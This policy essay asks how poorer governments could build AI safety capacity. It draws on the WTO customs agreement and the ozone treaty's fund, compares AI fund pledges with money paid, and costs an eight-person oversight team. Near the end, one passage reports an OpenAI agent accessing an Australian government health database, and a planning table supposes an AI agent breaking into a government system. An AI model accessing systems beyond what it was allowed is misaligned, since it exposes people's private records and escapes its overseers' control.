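International agreements on customs and on the ozone layer have given states with few resources later deadlines and aid on a large scale, and both have run long enough to have results.

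### How the customs agreement works

The World Trade Organization (WTO)'s Trade Facilitation Agreement took effect in February 2017 and aims to get goods across borders faster. Its measures range from publishing customs fees online to building a "single window", where a trader submits all the documents for a shipment once. Rich members had to apply the binding measures from the start. Each developing member sorts them into three categories:

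- Category A: measures it can apply at once, or within a year if it is one of the least developed countries;
- Category B: measures for which it needs more time;
- Category C: measures for which it needs both time and outside help.

The country makes this choice itself and the WTO publishes the result. It sets a date for each measure in Categories B and C, and describes the help it needs for those in Category C. A country that expects to miss a date warns the other members. It can then take up to 18 more months, or three years if it is among the least developed, without their approval. If it still lacks the capacity, a group of five independent experts examines the case and makes a recommendation. Meanwhile, the country is temporarily protected from a trade dispute over the missing measure.

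A country can therefore postpone a binding measure but can't drop it. Donors have softer obligations. They promise to "facilitate" help on terms that both sides accept, but not to give a fixed amount. For countries that cannot find a donor, the WTO runs a small facility that offers up to $30,000 to prepare a project and up to $200,000 to carry it out.

By 2022, five years after the agreement took effect, members had committed to have about three quarters of all measures in place, compared with around 40 percent for the least developed countries. Both figures are based on what governments say they have done. The gap is partly deliberate, because poorer countries chose later dates. WTO economists estimated in 2023 that the agreement had raised world trade by a little over 1 percent, with much larger gains in agricultural exports from the least developed countries. Some of those countries might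 have improved their customs offices anyway, but the estimate is some evidence that a long timetable did not make the agreement useless.

### How the ozone treaty paid for compliance

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries froze their use of CFCs in 1989 and, with a few exceptions, ended it by 1996. Developing countries that used little per person had until 1999 to freeze theirs. They then had to halve it by 2005, cut it by 85 percent by 2007 and end it in 2010.

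China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol until rich countries agreed in 1990 to set up a fund. The Multilateral Fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning what a country spends beyond what it would have spent anyway. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $1 million of new equipment to stop using CFCs. If it would have spent $300,000 replacing old machines anyway, and the new process saves $100,000, the incremental cost is $600,000. The fund refused to pay for converting CFC factories built after July 1995, so nobody could profit by building one and then asking for money to convert it.

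Rich countries contribute to the fund according to the scale the UN uses for its own budget. They have provided more than $4 billion since 1991, and the fund's budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million. Seven developing and seven rich countries sit on its executive committee, and a vote passes only with two thirds overall and a majority of each group. Besides converting factories, the fund helps pay for small ozone offices in more than 140 countries. Their staff collect data, help control imports and train customs officers. Many of these offices have had the fund's support for decades.

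Countries have eliminated about 99 percent of the ozone-destroying chemicals the treaty controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040. The fund was only one cause. Manufacturers also found affordable substitutes, and the treaty banned trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it. Not everyone complied. In 2018 scientists reported that air samples showed an unexpected rise in emissions of one CFC, which no government had disclosed. They later traced much of it to eastern China.

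### What AI policy could copy

International recommendations on AI are voluntary, so a ministry has no legal deadline to postpone, but it could still publish a list like the WTO's. The six officials might put the OECD's incident form in Category A and rules for buying AI in Category B, with a date next year. Tests in the country's main languages would go in Category C, with a price and a note of the missing skills. Bąk and colleagues want the UN's Global Dialogue to have a regular reporting cycle and to identify where implementation is failing and what support would help. Such lists would give the Dialogue something specific to check. A government could still put everything difficult in Category C and wait. The WTO uses dates and experts to discourage this, but a voluntary scheme would have little except embarrassment to discourage it.

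Paying incremental costs would work better for tests than for institutions. A hospital that buys a chatbot would pay for the subscription anyway, so the extra cost of testing it is mainly the nurses' and translators' time, which a ministry can itemise. The extra cost of an AI office is harder to agree on, because nobody knows what the government would otherwise have spent on supervising software.

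A long grace period is riskier for AI than it was for CFCs. The damage from one country's CFCs was spread thinly over the whole world, whereas a delay in checking a medical chatbot puts the patients using it at risk. Later deadlines make more sense for a general AI law or a national database.

Safety is also harder to count than tonnes of CFCs. A donor that paid for each published AI strategy would encourage governments to publish strategies without carrying them out. Paying for completed investigations would be better, though officials might then choose easy cases. The ozone offices may be the most useful feature to copy, because they give a few officials in each country steady support for long enough to learn the job.

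### Dias's five strategies

Dias offers five strategies for developing countries that want to check whether AI systems are trustworthy. She does not estimate their total cost, but each requires some staff and money.

| Strategy | What a government would do | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what to check | Assess national AI risks and list the qualities that matter | Experts in several fields, and time to reach the people affected |
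| Choose methods | Match each quality to a test, audit or certificate | Testers, or outside firms and universities that officials can supervise |
| Build capacity | Improve AI knowledge, computing, test data and skills | Most of the money, much of it from outside |
| Set criteria | Adopt laws, guidelines or technical standards | Lawyers, and someone to enforce any binding rules |
| Cooperate | Borrow experts, share tools and pool computing power | Willing partners, and staff to work with them |

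Computing costs vary widely. Evaluating medium-sized to large models usually takes at least four to eight high-end chips, and Google's cloud service rents out chips for about $500 to $64,000 a month. Training officials is cheaper. The non-profit AI Safety Asia trained Indonesian officials in courses of two days for directors and four days for senior managers who carry out policy. Such courses might help officials ask suppliers better questions, but wouldn't prepare them to test models themselves.

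Where resources are scarce, Dias would start with critical uses such as health care, education, energy, finance and national security. She would also check organisations' procedures, which is easier than testing their models. The ministry could ask whether the chatbot's supplier keeps records of changes and has someone responsible for errors. A supplier could pass this check and still sell a chatbot that mistranslates prescriptions, so the check should not replace a test on the ward.

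### Proposals for new safety institutes

Other proposals start by creating an institution. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, by Podar, Baffour and colleagues, calls for AI safety institutes in the Global South. Young campaigners from nine countries wrote the report and addressed it to governments in richer ones. They wanted a study of the obstacles within six months of the February 2025 Paris summit, and plans to implement the idea within two years. Existing institutes would help through partnerships, fellowships and joint arrangements for emergencies.

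The proposal sensibly begins with the obstacles, but two years is a short time to find money, hire testers and get access to models. A small state might be able to afford $500,000 a year, and the 2025 budget of Canada's institute was 73 times that. A cheaper institute could rely on a university's staff and test only local uses, though developers would have less reason to give it special access.

A country needs more than testers. Bąk and colleagues also list judges, members of parliament, auditors, procurement officials and incident responders. If the only trained people work at an institute, they may find a fault that no procurement official knows how to address in a contract. A state with few staff could first train the people who already buy and audit software, and join a regional institute later.

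### What donors have promised and paid

A large funding announcement may involve no money yet. CREWS, a fund for weather and climate warnings, describes a pledge as an expression of intent, which becomes a contribution only when the donor signs an agreement (CREWS's *Fund contributions*). Even then, the donor must pay and the fund must pass the money on before a ministry can hire anyone. A target comes before a pledge and is only the amount that organisers hope to raise.

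The UN's Global Fund for AI is still a proposal. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) suggests an initial $1 billion to $3 billion from governments, philanthropists and companies. In February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for $3 billion (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). In July he was still promising to present recommendations for the fund soon (Berker, *UN chief urges inclusive global governance for AI*, 2026). He leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, 2026), so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue the fund.

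The UN already has a Digital Cooperation Fund, but it is much smaller. Between its launch in 2023 and the end of 2025, it received $8.58 million, according to the UNDP Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026). It had transferred $5.68 million of this, all to UN bodies. Only three donors gave in 2025, and the only government among them was Switzerland, which gave $270,417.

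| Fund or programme | Amount | Position |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Fund for AI | $1–3 billion | Proposed |
| Africa AI fund | $60 billion | Announced in early 2025 |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative | $1 billion | Target |
| UAE's AI for Development initiative | $1 billion | Announced in November 2025 |
| UN Digital Cooperation Fund | $8.58 million | Received by the end of 2025 |
| The same UN fund | $5.68 million | Passed on to UN bodies by the end of 2025 |

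Even the $8.58 million was not all for AI, because the fund also supports digital identity and payment systems, among other things. Its AI projects have mostly been diplomatic, as the Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026) explains. They supported the process that created the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, and the fund is raising money to bring some delegates from developing countries to meetings. Delegates may learn a lot there, but their ministries still need people to test AI systems such as chatbots.

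The African Development Bank and UNDP have a larger plan, which aims to mobilise $1 billion, though that is a target and not money already paid. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that they are starting work on the plan, called the AI 10 Billion Initiative, in five countries. Some governments offer research funding or training instead. Britain and its partners announced £80 million for AI in development in 2023, partly for university laboratories in Africa, and China has promised the 5,000 training places mentioned earlier. ITU (2026) counts more than 785 AI activities by 55 UN bodies, but the count doesn't show how much each one spends.

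The United Nations warned in 2025 that several funds had been announced without clearly identified sources of money. It also found that, even if the $60 billion fund covered every African country, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing from the recent announcements. Official aid also fell by a record 23 percent in 2025, and the UN's development system expects to lose 21 percent of its revenue by 2027, according to International Health Policies' *IHP News 898* (2026).

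If the Global Fund raised $1 billion and divided it equally among the 92 states the UN classes as vulnerable, each would get about $11 million over two to four years. That would be a lot for a team of eight, but the fund might not spend it on safety. The UN wants every country to have a minimum capacity in skills, computing power, data, models, a national strategy and international cooperation, but it does not list testing or incident reporting separately. The fund might also tie payments to milestones. A national strategy would be an easy one to verify, and 84 percent of the least developed countries had none in 2024. A country could then earn its grant by building a computer centre and writing a strategy, even if its hospitals still had nobody to call when an AI system failed.

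### A plan for eight people

Suppose the government relieves the six officials of their work on spectrum licences and websites, adds a lawyer and a nurse, and gives the team $500,000 a year for AI safety. Eight salaries of $1,500 a month, plus 25% for pensions and other employment costs, come to $180,000 a year, which leaves $320,000.

The World Internet Conference advises governments to contain harms that are frequent and spread fast, monitor those that build up slowly, and test before deployment where the damage could be widespread and hard to reverse. The team can't test frontier models before their release, so it starts with systems that hospitals and welfare offices already use or are about to buy.

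| Task | Choice | Staff | Cost beyond salaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident form and definitions | Adopt unchanged | 0.25 | $5,000 |
| Foreign tests of dangerous capabilities | Borrow | 0.5 | $5,000 |
| The cyber team's reporting line, for attacks | Borrow | 0.25 | $20,000 |
| Language and bias tests, shared with neighbours | Borrow | 0.5 | $50,000 |
| Purchasing rules and a list of the government's AI systems | Build | 1.5 | $20,000 |
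| Tests of systems in local use | Build | 2 | $90,000 |
| Answering and investigating reports | Build | 2 | $60,000 |
| Panel of patients, welfare claimants and front-line staff | Build | 0.5 | $25,000 |
| Management and emergency reserve | Build | 0.5 | $45,000 |
| General AI law, national institute, computing cluster, public database | Postpone | 0 | $0 |
| Total | | 8 | $320,000 |

Half of the staff test AI systems or investigate incident reports. If a test takes one official three months, two officials can complete eight a year, with about $11,000 per test for nurses, translators and access fees. Two investigators, each with about 220 working days a year, can handle 88 cases if each case takes five days. If the list contains 40 AI systems, the team should first test those that could injure someone or cut off a family's income. For the rest, it would have to rely on suppliers' documents.

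The purchasing rules come first because the finance ministry may be able to issue them without waiting for parliament. A contract could require the supplier to name the model, announce changes to it, keep logs for two years and let nurses test the chatbot before each renewal. It could also let the hospital end the contract without a penalty if the supplier refuses. These terms would not bind private clinics, which is the main gap in the plan.

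The team should decide in advance what would make it bring a postponed task forward or expand an existing one, because postponed tasks could otherwise easily be put off indefinitely.

| Event | Task to move up |
|---|---|
| A supplier withholds logs after a serious injury, or most serious reports come from private clinics | A short law that lets the team demand evidence |
| An AI agent breaks into a government system, at home or abroad | Security checks with the cyber team |
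| Investigators receive more than 88 cases in a year | A searchable database and a third investigator |
| Hospitals start running their own modified open-weight models | Hardware for testing them |
| Neighbours commit staff and money for five years, and a developer offers access to its models | A shared institute |

One of these events has already happened in Australia, where the prime minister disclosed in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A poorer country's health records may be less well protected than Australia's, so the team should spend part of its reserve in the first year finding out what an agent could access.

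### Objections to the plan

Supporters of a common baseline could object that if a hundred states each wrote such a plan, each would postpone something different. This plan postpones the public database, so a hospital in Sweden might never hear of the mistranslated prescription. The team can fix this cheaply by submitting its serious cases, with patients' names removed, to the AI Incident Database. But it can't stop other governments from postponing the form, and if enough of them do, the team will have few reports from other countries to match with its own.

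People who favour reliance would say that the plan builds too much, because a team of two testers loses half its capacity if one leaves for a better-paid job. The objection is sound. The team could reduce the risk by agreeing with neighbouring states to divide up the testing of products they all use, but it would still need someone who can test the hospital's own version on the ward.

For local participation, the worst feature is that officials chose the priorities before asking anyone. The panel gets 5 percent of the budget and has no power. Letting it choose two of the eight systems to test each year would cost nothing extra, though officials might not like its choices. Even then, complaints about how the police use AI should go to an ombudsman or a court, not to a government team.

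A finance minister who puts development first could point out that $500,000 would employ 83 nurses at $6,000 a year. There is no evidence that the team would do more good than the nurses. It might, if it caught an error like the one in the invented welfare case, where software cut off 3,000 households. At $20 a month each, those households would lose $720,000 in a year. Restoring the payments would get money to people who need it and have a right to it, though it would not create new wealth. The minister could reasonably ask for a review after two years, and cut the team if it had neither changed a contract nor corrected a serious error.

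Dependence on donors worries people on every side of the debate. Most grants last one to three years, while institutions take a decade to build, according to a white paper by the charity Emirates Foundation and the consultancy Oliver Wyman, described in Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026). Donors can also shape decisions. Bąk and colleagues warn that governments without their own experts may in effect leave lawmaking to foreign consultants or companies.

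Suppose a donor provides $300,000 of the $500,000 and leaves after three years. The government's $200,000 would cover the eight salaries and the purchasing rules, so the team could still answer nurses' calls and negotiate contracts, but it could no longer pay for tests. If the donor had been paying the salaries, the government would have to find $180,000 quickly or lose the people who knew how to do the work. The government should therefore pay the staff itself and use grants for things that last, such as translated test questions. It could also start writing the cost of future tests into suppliers' contracts while the donor is still there. Suppliers would probably raise their prices, but the hospital would then know the cost of checking a chatbot before deciding whether to buy it.
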